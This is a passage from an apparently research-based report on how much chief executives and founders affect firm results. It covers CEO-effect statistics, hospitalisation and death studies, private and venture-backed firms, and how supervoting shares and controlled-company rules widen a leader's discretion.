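Step 4 includes the effect of anything else that happens to change when the chief executive does. If firm D did badly in its first two years because of a fire at its main plant, the calculation would still attribute the shortfall to its first chief executive.

*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza 2014) tried to measure this problem. Fitza found a CEO effect of 17.7% in the accounts of about 1,400 large American firms from 1993 to 2012. Fitza then replaced every profit figure with a random number, leaving the firms, industries and executives unchanged, so that any remaining CEO effect had to come from chance. The effect still averaged 13.3% over 100 trials. Fitza subtracted 13.8%, the top of the range that chance produced, and concluded that only 3.9% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

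Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and found an effect of 18.0% in real data and 11.0% in random data. They argued that the effect in the random data comes from the number of variables. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, so step 4 adds 2,228 variables to explain 20,348 yearly results. Each variable fits, on average, one part in 20,347 of the random variation by chance, so together they should fit 10.95%, almost exactly what Quigley and Graffin found. A standard correction for the number of variables (adjusted R-squared) reduced the effect to zero in the random data but only to 13.0% in the real data.

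Fitza's subtraction seems to have been too large. Luck accounts for all the variation in the random data but at most about 54% in the real data, where the four sources explain the other 46% after the correction. The accidental fit should therefore be about 6 points (0.54 × 11), which leaves a CEO effect of about 12%. Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which groups executives within firms and firms within industries. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

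This settles the question only if luck in one year is independent of luck in the next. Quigley and Graffin conceded that a chief executive might benefit from a product developed under a predecessor, or might inherit a scandal, as Mary Barra did with General Motors' faulty ignition switches. They thought such events would hide real differences between executives about as often as they created false ones, so the errors would cancel out. But independent errors increase the variance even if they average zero. Suppose leaders' true effects are +2 or −2 points, and luck independently adds or subtracts another 2. Half the leaders will then appear to have no effect and the other half an effect of +4 or −4, which doubles the variance from 4 to 8.

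Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use. Luck that carries over from year to year could look like a CEO effect. If half of each year's luck carries over, the variance of an executive's average luck over five years is about 45% of the variance of a single year's luck, compared with 20% if the years are independent. A model that assumes independent years would attribute the difference to leadership.

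Estimates also depend on the method and on which results researchers study. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, found a much larger effect than usual by describing each executive's circumstances in more detail. Bris and Zargari concluded that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns, according to Board Agenda (2021). A low figure is less surprising for stock returns because share prices already include what investors expect of a chief executive, so a leader who is exactly as good as expected may earn shareholders only an ordinary return.

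A comparison between free and constrained executives can be valid even if luck inflates the estimates of their effect, as long as it inflates them by a similar amount in both groups. This is doubtful, because according to the theory, executives are freest in growing, changeable markets, where firms' results probably vary most for other reasons too.

### Industries, countries and decades

Lieberson and O'Connor found in 1972 that the CEO effect was larger in fast-growing industries and those that advertise heavily than in slow-growing and commodity industries, which is consistent with the theory. In *When Does Leadership Matter?*, Wasserman, Anand and Nohria (2010) developed a "contingent opportunities" view, in which a chief executive's influence depends on the firm's situation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do CEOs Matter?*, a summary of an early version of their work, lists the firm's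 available resources as one of the conditions, which fits the idea that spare money gives executives discretion.

The consultancy BCG has published figures by sector. In BCG's *Leadership Matters*, the gap between the best and worst fifths of chief executives is 20 percentage points a year after adjusting for other factors. It is 23 points in information technology, communications and consumer discretionary businesses, but only 14 to 17 points in real estate, utilities and finance. This is the order that the theory predicts. However, any ranking of executives by results will put more distance between the top and bottom fifths where results vary more, even if the executives are all equally good. (BCG also sells advice to chief executives, who may like to hear that they matter.)

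Leaders might also matter more in complex industries for a reason that has little to do with who can overrule them. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos present a theory in which managers choose how to use their limited attention. In complex environments, managers concentrate on what they already know, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different firms. In simpler environments, how managers allocate their attention reduces these differences. A software firm might therefore depend more on its leader than a gas utility does, even if both had equally strict boards.

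*When do leaders matter?* (2014) avoids some of these problems by comparing organisations in the same industry that have different forms of ownership and governance. Leaders had the most influence where ownership and governance gave weak or ambiguous guidance about what the organisation was for.

In *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, Crossland and Hambrick (2007) argued that national values, typical ownership patterns and the way boards work constrain chief executives more in some countries than in others. They studied three countries and, as Quigley and Hambrick report, found a far larger CEO effect in American firms than in Japanese ones. They attributed the difference to cultural attitudes towards individual action, uncertainty and risk.

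In *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011), Crossland and Hambrick extended the comparison to 15 countries and measured discretion itself. Chief executives had more discretion in countries with more individualism and more tolerance of uncertainty, and the CEO effect was larger where discretion was greater. Crossland and Hambrick concluded that national institutions change executives' influence by changing how free they are. This is the most direct test of whether chief executives account for more of a firm's results where they are freer, but the effective sample for differences between countries is only 15. Countries that value individualism may also choose more varied people as chief executives, which would increase the CEO effect even if chief executives were equally free in every country.

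Quigley and Hambrick looked for changes within one country. They collected 18,467 yearly results, covering 1950 to 2009, for 1,015 American firms in 30 industries. They also identified 2,732 chief executives, often from old newspapers and company registers. The next table gives their findings for profit as a percentage of sales.

| Share of the variance, in % | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
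|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Industry | 38.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Firm | 41.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Chief executive | 4.1 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Unexplained | 12.3 | 42.6 | 44.7 |

The CEO effect roughly quadrupled. It also rose for the other two measures (return on assets, and market value relative to book value), and it rose when Quigley and Hambrick used multilevel models. They suggested three reasons: investors began to demand higher returns, which required bolder strategies; competition became faster and more intense; and chief executives gained more options, such as outsourcing and foreign markets. Having more options is almost by definition having more discretion. But the study did not measure discretion, so these are possible explanations, not findings.

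The table is also compatible with a rise in luck. Chief executives accounted for about a third as much variance as the unexplained part in the first period (4.1 against 12.3) and only slightly more than a third in the last (16.2 against 44.7). If business became more volatile, and some shocks lasted for years, the CEO effect and the unexplained share would rise together much as they did. The industry's share fell from 38.7% to 3.7%, but the typical spread of profits roughly tripled, from 3.9 to 12.4 percentage points, so the variance due to industry was about the same in absolute terms. The fall in its share therefore does not show that industries constrained firms less.

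### Do powerful chief executives produce more extreme results?

If discretion lets leaders act on their own views, and their views differ, firms with powerful leaders should have more varied results. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) tested this prediction in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*. They reasoned that a group's decision is a compromise, which evens out its members' mistakes. For instance, if four executives have equal influence and make independent errors, the typical error of their average is half that of one executive deciding alone.

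Adams and colleagues studied 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, using data from 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the firm, was the only company executive on the board, or held the main titles alone (for example, both chairman and president). For each month, they measured the gap between a company's stock return and the return predicted from the overall market. They then tested whether this gap, in either direction, was larger under powerful chief executives, after adjusting for factors such as firm size, age, debt and industry.

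Having a founder as chief executive increased the typical deviation by about 18.5%. Being the only executive on the board increased it by 4.6%, while concentrated titles made no significant difference. Founder-led firms also varied more over time, with stock returns about 22% more volatile, so the result does not come only from some founders doing consistently well and others consistently badly.

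Adams and colleagues used the industry ratings of discretion to compare the top 40% of industries with the bottom 40%. Power had virtually no effect on the variability of stock returns in low-discretion industries, but all three kinds of power increased it in high-discretion industries. The interaction between power and discretion was statistically significant, which is direct evidence that discretion moderates the effect of power. The result also fits the idea that a founder's position inside the firm does not remove the limits that the industry sets.

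The founder result in particular warrants caution. Founders ran the company in only 9% of the yearly observations, the equivalent of about 30 firms. The comparison by discretion also did not adjust for individual industries, because that adjustment would have overlapped with the ratings. If founder-led firms were concentrated in the most volatile of the high-discretion industries, their results would look more variable whatever their founders did. Founder-led firms also had higher average profits, but this may be a selection effect, because a founder who still runs a Fortune 500 company has almost by definition been successful.

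Another of their results suggests that sharing decisions matters more than monitoring. Chief executives who helped choose new directors should face weaker oversight, but their companies' results were no more variable than others'. Other senior managers may do most of the moderating of a chief executive's decisions, and the chief executive can replace them. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, a study of 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, found that managers the chief executive had appointed affected performance more than those already there, and that the difference grew with the chief executive's time in the job.

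### Do managers carry a style from firm to firm?

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) studied companies' policies because studies of profit cannot show whether leaders have consistent preferences. They followed just over 500 top managers who had worked at two or more large American firms for at least three years each. If all of a manager's firms borrowed more heavily while that manager was there than at other times, the manager may have been the reason.

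Knowing who the managers were helped explain most policies. It raised the share of variation explained from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, from 78% to 83% for research spending and from 39% to 41% for debt. Managers also seemed to bring their policies with them to new firms. If a manager's first firm spent one unit more on research than expected, the second tended to spend about 0.65 units more than expected. This relation almost disappeared when Bertrand and Schoar looked at the second firm in the three years before the manager arrived, which suggests that the firm had not already been moving in that direction.

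Even so, Bertrand and Schoar said they were not estimating a causal effect, because firms do not choose managers at random. A board that wants to expand the firm may hire someone known for acquisitions and wait for that person to arrive before buying anything.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared changes of chief executive that the firm had chosen with departures unrelated to its situation. Company policies changed no more than usual after the unrelated departures, but unusually much after the chosen changes, especially when the board probably had many candidates to pick from. Fee and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that chief executives do cause changes in policy, but ones the board expects when it hires them. They also found that managers did not take their styles to new employers, and argued that the standard statistical test for style was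 unsuitable.

The finding about unchosen departures is weaker evidence against leaders' influence than it appears. When a chief executive leaves unexpectedly, a board that is happy with the firm's strategy will probably choose a similar successor. Policies would then stay the same even if both executives were completely free to change them.

The statistical objection has since become stronger. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's work and mostly found weaker effects. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where they had never worked, and these imaginary careers explained companies' policies about as well as the real ones. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, defends the general approach and shows with simulated data that random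 reassignment can miss real effects when few managers change firms. Carow recommends first checking whether the test would detect an effect of known size in the same data. A good statistical fit is therefore no longer much evidence that managers have a style, though the reassignment test does not prove that they have none.

This also affects newer work that seems to support the theory of discretion. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) followed managers between firms and found that they influenced how strongly a company's shares moved with the market. The influence was greater in smaller firms and, according to another version of the paper, in firms without an independent board. Managers should be freer in both kinds of firm, but small firms' shares also tend to be more erratic, so a spurious effect might be larger in those firms too.

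Chief executives probably affect a firm's results and policies, and probably more where they are freer, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. For listed companies with ordinary boards, Fee and colleagues' results suggest that much of what looks like a leader's personal style is what the board wanted when it hired them.

That explanation is less convincing for a founder whom no board hired. But founders who never leave are mostly missing from this research. Fitza excluded firms that had only one chief executive throughout, as did Quigley and Graffin, and Bertrand and Schoar could study only managers who changed firms. Including these founders in a variance decomposition would not help, because the method cannot separate a firm's effect from that of the only person who has ever run it. If firm A in the example had kept one leader for all four years, the method would attribute its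 three-point advantage over its industry entirely to the firm, even if the leader had created all of it.

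## Do leaders matter more in private, founder-run firms?

Private firms often depend heavily on the person who runs them, and their sales and profits tend to fall sharply when a founder dies or an owner retires. These losses are weaker evidence of discretion than they seem, because a firm can depend on someone who has little freedom. A private firm leader's freedom depends largely on who else owns the firm. Founders who raise money from venture capitalists (investors who buy stakes in young companies and often join their boards) tend to lose control of the board as the company grows, and many lose their jobs.

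### What private ownership changes

Most research on discretion, including the main estimates of the CEO effect, covers companies listed on a stock exchange. Investors judge the decisions of these companies' leaders every day through the share price, and boards often tie the leaders' pay to it. If the price falls far enough, an outsider can buy a majority of the shares and replace the leaders. Listed companies also have to publish detailed accounts, which critics can use to challenge the leaders' decisions. A private firm has no market price, nobody can buy control of it unless the owners agree to sell, and in the United States it usually doesn't have to publish accounts.

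Private ownership can also constrain a firm's leaders. Most shareholders of a large listed company own too little of it to spend much time monitoring its managers, but an investor who owns a third of a private firm has good reason to sit on its board and ask questions. Ewens and Malenko point out in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* that venture-backed firms don't face the governance rules of listed companies and have less separation between owners and managers. A leader who is also the owner has more freedom as a result, while a hired manager who works close to the owner has less.

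Being private and being founder-controlled are separate conditions. A founder can control a listed company through supervoting shares, and investors can control a private one.

### Chief executives in hospital

The CEO effect is hard to measure because boards choose when to change leaders and whom to hire. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying illness, which reduces a chief executive's involvement without any decision by the board.

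Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter? Evidence from Hospitalization Events*, matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. Danish limited companies must file accounts and name their chief executive even if they are not listed. The state pays for nearly all hospital care, so a chief executive's illness does not leave the firm with medical bills. The researchers compared each firm with itself, under the same chief executive, in years with and without a hospital stay. Because the chief executive was the same in both sets of years, a difference between them could not be the result of the board hiring someone to suit its existing plans.

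A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. For a firm with $10 million of assets, that is about $50,000 of profit in the year. The absence from work is usually much longer than the hospital stay itself. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year on average, compared with seven for those who were never in hospital. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

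A company's performance might affect whether its chief executive goes to hospital, since a bad year could make them ill and a quiet year could seem a good time for an operation. To test for this, Bennedsen and colleagues looked separately at illnesses that doctors do not link to stress and at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. They also replaced the length of each stay with a prediction based on how often the same diagnosis kept other Danes in hospital for a long time. All three checks gave similar results.

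The effect was larger in family-controlled firms than in others, and also large in firms without a board. It was larger in growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, where Bennedsen and colleagues say managerial discretion is especially valuable. A summary by INSEAD, Bennedsen's business school, reports that profits fell more where power was more concentrated at the top. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), covered 8,798 firms. It found that when the chief executive was in hospital, profits, sales and investment all fell in the faster-growing half of industries, but only profits fell consistently in the slower-growing half. The researchers suggest that chief executives in slow-growing industries contribute more by cutting costs than by expanding the firm. This fits the theory of discretion quite well, since a leader in a stagnant market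 has few chances to expand.

Most companies in the researchers' main database were private, so the family result is about who controls a firm rather than whether it is private. The result could also have a cause other than the boss's freedom to make decisions. A small family firm may have nobody else who can approve an order or negotiate with the bank, so work stops when the boss is away, even if any competent boss would have approved the same orders.

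Hospital stays are also a poor way to detect the influence of a leader's beliefs. Suppose a chief executive has decided that every product needs an extra month of safety tests. The tests will continue while she is in hospital, so comparing the firm before and during her stay won't reveal her influence on them. Bennedsen and colleagues' method mainly measures the value of day-to-day management, so it could show a small effect even at a firm whose leader's beliefs had shaped nearly everything it did.

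### Founders who die and owners who retire

A death removes a leader permanently, so the firm has time to change course. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs, comparing firms that lost an entrepreneur with firms that did not. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study used tax data for 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and counted anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at its founding as an entrepreneur. Small start-ups often closed after a death. Larger ones tended to survive but grew less, and their sales were about 60% lower on average. Firms more than eight years old also had a large, lasting loss of sales. The loss was smaller if the entrepreneur had invested in the firm but not worked there.

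Becker and Hvide found much stronger effects when the chief executive who died had founded the firm than when they had not, which suggests that a sudden change of leader in a young company does not explain the whole effect. They had reached the same conclusion in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), an earlier study of the deaths of 205 majority owners. The firms in that sample showed no sign of recovery four or five years later, and disruption alone would probably not last that long. They were also twice as likely to go bankrupt. Creditors take control in a Norwegian bankruptcy, so these firms had not simply closed because the heirs lost interest.

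Some of the extra damage from a founder's death, compared with a hired chief executive's, may come from losing an owner rather than from anything special about the founder. A founder's large block of shares usually passes to heirs, who may disagree with each other or need cash, whereas the owners are still there after a hired chief executive dies and can appoint someone else.

The 2015 paper also seems to conflict with the Danish result on families. Firms in which a relative of the founder was a co-owner from the start coped better with the founder's death than other firms, although they made up less than 6% of the sample. Both results could be right, because a relative who already owns shares has the authority and the motive to take over after a death but may not step in during a few weeks' illness. If so, family firms depend heavily on the boss from day to day but are better prepared for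 the boss's death.

The results differ for older, listed companies. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study in which Bruce Johnson and others examined 53 deaths among senior managers of listed American firms. Share prices fell on average, but rose when a founder who was still chief executive died, and a later study by Pérez-González confirmed this with newer data. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) found that the deaths of listed companies' chief executives often raise or lower share prices a lot, and concluded that many chief executives reduce shareholder value.

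A rise in the share price doesn't mean that the founder had little influence. A founder with wide latitude of objectives would have had a lot of influence, and the other shareholders might expect to be better off without them. Shareholders might also hope for a takeover that the founder would have blocked. These studies don't show that founders matter more in private firms than in listed ones, because sales at a Norwegian start-up and the share price of an established American company measure different things.

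The largest estimates come from American owner-managers. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Smith, Yagan and colleagues used tax records linking 11 million firms to their owners. These were "pass-through" firms, whose profits the government taxes as the owners' personal income. The researchers matched firms whose owners died before old age, and who had earned over $1 million the year before, to similar firms whose owners did not die. Profits in the two groups moved together until the death, then fell by 82% at the firms that lost an owner. Profits fell by 83% after an owner retired, which the researchers inferred when a firm that had paid the owner wages for four years then paid none for two. Averaging across several groups of high earners, they attributed about three-quarters of these firms' profits to the owners personally.

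The firms in the study are mostly ordinary businesses with one to three owners. A typical firm owned by someone in the top 0.1% of earners is a car dealer, drinks distributor or large law firm with about 100 employees and $20 million in sales. Venture-backed start-ups are largely absent because they usually have more than one class of shares, and American law bars such companies from the main corporate form in the study.

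Part of the fall in profits is probably due to accounting. Suppose a firm earns $1.3 million a year before paying the person who runs it. The owner takes $100,000 in wages and the other $1.2 million as profit, because this reduces the tax bill. When the owner retires, the firm hires an equally good manager for $500,000, which leaves a profit of $800,000. Profit has fallen by a third, although the business is as successful as before. Smith and colleagues themselves found that firms cut their wage bills and reported higher profits after switching to pass-through status. Their estimate is a good measure of how much of an owner's income is really a reward for work, which was their main question, but it doesn't measure how much worse the firm would do under somebody else.

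### Skill, contacts and beliefs

A fall in profit shows that the person mattered but doesn't show why. Smith and colleagues' definition of human capital includes an owner's labour, networks, reputation and even ability to extract money from others. Medeiros isolated one possible reason, access to credit, by combining death records with confidential loan data for Brazilian start-ups. Losing a founder reduced a start-up's credit by 63%, mainly where the founder was also a manager. Such a start-up might have to shrink even if its new leader had the same skills and opinions as the old one, because the bank trusted the founder and doesn't yet trust the successor.

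Contacts and skill also differ from discretion. If a lobbyist's clients would all leave when she retired, her firm could not survive without her. Yet those clients may decide what she works on, what she charges and when she is available. She would then be indispensable but have little of what Hambrick and Finkelstein call latitude of action.

To detect the influence of a leader's beliefs, a researcher would have to know what the leader wanted and look at what the firm does. In the earlier formula for spending on precaution, S = (1−d)E + dL, E is the spending that outside pressure alone would produce, L is the leader's ideal and d is the leader's discretion. Suppose that E is 5% of the budget and that two founders die, one with an ideal of 2% and the other with an ideal of 20%. Suppose also that both successors have an ideal of 11% and the same discretion as the founders.

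| Discretion (d) | Founder's ideal | Spending under the founder | Spending under the successor | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 4.4% | 6.2% | +1.8 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 8.0% | 6.2% | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 2.6% | 9.8% | +7.2 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 17.0% | 9.8% | −7.2 |

The changes are four times as large where discretion is four times as high, as the theory predicts. But they cancel out, so the average change in spending after all founders' deaths would be zero at either level of discretion. Losses of skill and contacts do not cancel out, because nearly all of them reduce sales and profits. Studies of deaths therefore detect the effects of skill and contacts easily, but can miss the effects of beliefs entirely unless the researchers know what each founder thought.

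### How easily private firms replace their leaders

Dismissal is more closely connected with a manager's freedom, since the threat of it is the main way for owners to stop a manager from doing something they dislike. Gao, Harford and Li (2017), in *CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms*, compared listed companies with large private ones. They found that listed companies changed their chief executives more often, and that worse performance raised the chance of a change more at listed companies than at private ones.

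This difference has several possible causes, and only some of them would mean that private firms give their leaders more freedom. Gao and colleagues investigated the quality of accounting information, the supply of candidates, the chief executive's power, the structure of the board and of ownership, and how far ahead investors look. A powerful chief executive whom nobody dares to dismiss clearly has discretion. Patient investors also give a manager more latitude, because a strategy can lose money for a while before it works. But if a private firm keeps a poor manager only because it can't find a better one, the owners may still overrule that manager often.

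Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given level of earlier performance, results improved more after a change of chief executive at private firms than at public ones. Private owners may wait too long to replace a chief executive, which leaves more to fix. Or they may know their firms well enough to tell a bad manager from bad luck, and replace only the bad managers. Only the first explanation implies that leaders of private firms have more freedom from their owners.

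Private equity buyouts, in which an investment fund buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, support the second explanation. Cornelli and Karakaş (2013), in *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, studied companies that such funds had taken off the stock exchange. After the buyouts, the companies changed their chief executives less often, and the changes depended less on performance. Both tendencies were stronger where the fund's own people were more involved in the board, and those companies also had better operating performance. An owner who attends the meetings knows why profits fell and can influence what happens next without dismissing the chief executive. Chief executives of these companies have safer jobs than before the buyout, but probably no more freedom to pursue aims that the owner doesn't share.

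### Whom managers think they answer to

Mullins and Schoar (2015), in *How do CEOs see their Roles?*, surveyed 800 chief executives in 22 emerging economies and found that their views of the job varied with the ownership of the firm. Founders, and chief executives of firms with more family involvement, felt more accountable to employees and banks than to shareholders. They were also more hierarchical, and saw their role more as maintaining the status quo than as bringing about change. Chief executives of non-family firms put more emphasis on maximising shareholder value. Mullins and Schoar concluded that ownership explained these views about as well as country or industry did.

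Founders' weak sense of accountability to shareholders is unsurprising, since a founder who owns most of the shares would mainly be answering to himself. Their sense of duty to employees is more informative because it suggests that many have aims beyond profit and the latitude of objectives to pursue them. A leader who feels accountable to banks, however, has a constraint that voting power can't remove.

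Leaders who are free to make bold changes can still prefer the status quo. A founder has often already built the company she wanted, so she has less reason than a newly hired manager to change it. Her beliefs might explain almost everything about the firm, but a study that looked for changes in strategy could easily miss their influence.

Hired managers in family firms work in the same kind of firm as the founders in the survey and may have equally strong opinions, but they seem to have much less control. Mullins told Smith Brain Trust (2015), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, that these managers apparently can't impose the kind of management they want because "the family still controls the levers."

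The survey links executives' beliefs to ownership, but it did not measure what their firms then did. Ownership also may not have caused the differences in belief, because people who care about employees may be more likely to start firms, and families may hire managers who share their outlook.

### Founders with investors on the board

Venture-backed companies are the main exception to the idea that founders of private firms do as they like. In the STVP talk *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), Noam Wasserman, who has studied when founders lose the top job, says that finishing the first product and raising a round of funding both increase the chance that a founder will be replaced. He calls this the paradox of entrepreneurial success, because founders usually celebrate both events.

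One likely reason founders are replaced as chief executives is that a company with a finished product needs someone who can sell it, and the inventor may not be that person. Another is that every round of investment gives outsiders more shares and often more board seats. Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003) adds that founders are more attached to the firm than later chief executives and own much more of it, which gives them more control. Many also stay on after a successor takes over, so losing the title doesn't always end their influence. In Quigley and Hambrick's study of listed firms, a predecessor who remained as chair could similarly hold back a new chief executive.

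Ewens and Malenko found that a typical venture-backed board starts with four members and is controlled by the entrepreneurs. After the second financing, the median board has independent directors who hold the deciding vote between the entrepreneurs and the investors. Boards are especially likely to have these directors when the two sides have more to disagree about. Later, the investors take control, and the independent directors change from mediators into advisers.

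Suppose a founder wants to delay a product by six months for more safety tests. While she controls the board, she can do it. If the board later has two founders, two investors and one independent director, she has to persuade the independent director. Once investors hold the majority, she has to persuade at least some of them, and they may want to sell their shares within a few years. Her belief in testing and her knowledge of the product may be the same throughout, but she now has fewer options that powerful parties will accept.

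Investors can also help a company by replacing its founder. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that start-ups that had replaced a founder did worse on average, but suspected that this was because investors step in when a company is already in trouble. They therefore used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete clauses, which restrict employees from joining a rival. These laws affect how easily a start-up can hire outside executives to replace a founder, whatever the state of its business. Measured this way, replacing founders improved performance. The method assumes that the laws affect start-ups only through founder replacement, which is questionable because they also affect how easily start-ups can hire engineers and sales staff.

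Ewens and Marx's result is compatible with the damage that Becker and Hvide found after founders' deaths in Norway. A founder's death comes at a random time, and the firm has to take whatever successor it can find. When investors replace a founder, they choose the timing, usually have a successor in mind, and can keep the founder on as an adviser. Founders may therefore be very valuable to most young firms even if some of those firms need someone else to run them.

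A company can keep its founder's ideas after the founder leaves. Becker and Hvide mention a 2009 study by Steven Kaplan and others of 156 fast-growing companies that later went public. Almost none changed their line of business between receiving venture money and listing, although their management teams changed quite often. The founders' early beliefs about what to build seem to have persisted after many of the founders left. But companies that had to abandon their first idea may have been less likely to go public, in which case the sample would make founders' ideas look more durable than they are.

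Venture-backed companies are few and unusual. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* notes that they have more money and better growth prospects than other new firms, and that decisions to replace their founders often follow investors' beliefs about what is best for the business. Most small firms never face this kind of investor pressure. Frontier AI developers need far more money than a founder could supply, so they resemble venture-backed companies more than owner-managed car dealers, and the evidence on owner-managers is a poor guide to how much freedom their leaders have.

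### Which private leaders are freest

The private leader with the most latitude of objectives is probably a founder or owner-manager with no outside shareholders and no debts. Customers, regulators and a lack of money may still leave this person with few options. Founders with venture investors start out nearly as free from oversight and have more money to spend, but they typically lose that freedom as the company raises more money, unless they have negotiated to keep control. Chief executives of companies owned by private equity firms have fairly secure jobs, but the owners watch them closely. Hired managers in family firms may have the least freedom of these private leaders, and less than many heads of listed companies. This ranking is rough because it combines evidence from different countries and kinds of firm.

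None of the studies described so far tests beliefs, private ownership and discretion together. The 2013 study of chief executives' politics measured beliefs and power, but not in private firms. Bennedsen and colleagues studied private firms and measured concentrated power, but had no information about beliefs. Li and Tang's survey of Chinese manufacturers perhaps comes closest, because it measured overconfidence and many constraints in a sample that presumably included many unlisted firms. However, it did not compare listed firms with unlisted ones.

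A joint test would need a very large sample. The researcher would estimate how much discretion changes the effect of belief in private firms, do the same in listed firms, and subtract one from the other. With N firms split evenly, this calculation uses eight averages from N/8 firms each, so its standard error is

√(8 × σ²/(N/8)) = 8σ/√N

This standard error is twice that of the ordinary interaction between belief and discretion, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many firms. For a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the required number of firms rises from 784 to 3,136.

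Data on leaders' beliefs are also hard to combine with data on private firms' spending. In the United States, political donations are public even when the donor works for a private firm, but most private firms do not publish what they spend. Danish and Norwegian firms file accounts, but these do not cover their leaders' beliefs. Researchers can partly get around this by studying companies that list on a stock exchange while their founders keep control, because the company stops being private but the leader, the leader's beliefs and the balance of votes stay much the same.

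## What do supervoting shares and nonprofit control do to a leader's freedom?

Supervoting shares let a founder sell most of a company without giving the buyers enough votes to dismiss her. Nonprofit control removes owners who want profits, but the leader still answers to a board and has no shares to outvote it with. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company legally required to balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Its shareholders can still replace the directors, but it is harder for them to win a lawsuit over a decision that cost them money. Each arrangement can widen a leader's latitude of objectives. In theory, that should give the leader's beliefs more influence, though most of the evidence is indirect.

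### Control with one eleventh of the equity

Suppose that a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If she owns a fraction f of the equity, her share of the votes is

10f / (10f + (1 − f)) = 10f / (1 + 9f)

This is more than half when 20f > 1 + 9f, which means f > 1/11. She therefore has a majority with just over 9.1% of the equity. (With k votes per share instead of ten, the threshold is 1/(k + 1).)

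| Founder's share of the equity | Votes if all shares carry one | Votes if hers carry ten | Her part of a $100 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34.5% | $5 million |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | $9.1 million |
| 20% | 20% | 71.4% | $20 million |
| 40% | 40% | 87.0% | $40 million |

A founder's share of the equity matters as much as her share of the votes. If she controls the company but owns 10% of the equity, $100 million of company spending on something only she wants costs her $10 million. In Williamson's terms, supervoting shares make an expense preference cheaper to indulge, whether for private jets or safety research.

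Supervoting shares also let a founder raise more money by selling shares before she loses control. If all shares carry one vote, a founder with 60% of a company loses her majority once the company has issued one new share for every five existing ones. If her shares carry ten votes and all other shares carry one, the company can issue about 28 new shares for every five existing ones before that happens. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk controls more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX with about 42% of the equity. Votes can also be separated from equity entirely. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single share, held by Anthropic's co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no economic rights.

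A founder with a majority of the votes doesn't have to worry about hostile takeovers or activist hedge funds that campaign for board seats. This protection probably matters most when the company is doing badly. Ponomareva and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which boards rarely challenged managers unless performance had fallen sharply. So a founder and a hired chief executive might have similar freedom in good years, and differ only when an unusual strategy starts to lose money.

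### What exchanges and courts still require

American stock exchanges adopted a policy in 1994 that lets a company go public with several classes of shares but bars a listed company from reducing its existing shareholders' votes. A founder who wants lasting control therefore has to arrange it before listing. Investors may not put up much resistance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) notes that venture capitalists have commonly treated a listing as a chance to cash out, and that Google's successful listing in 2004 showed founders that the market would accept unequal votes.

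If one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq class the company as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some of their rules. It doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. It still needs an independent audit committee and has to publish accounts like any other listed company.

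The exemption may change less than it seems to. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, and found that dual-class and single-class companies had boards of similar size with similar proportions of non-executive directors. But a founder who controls the votes also chooses the non-executives, so she can easily replace even a board that looks independent.

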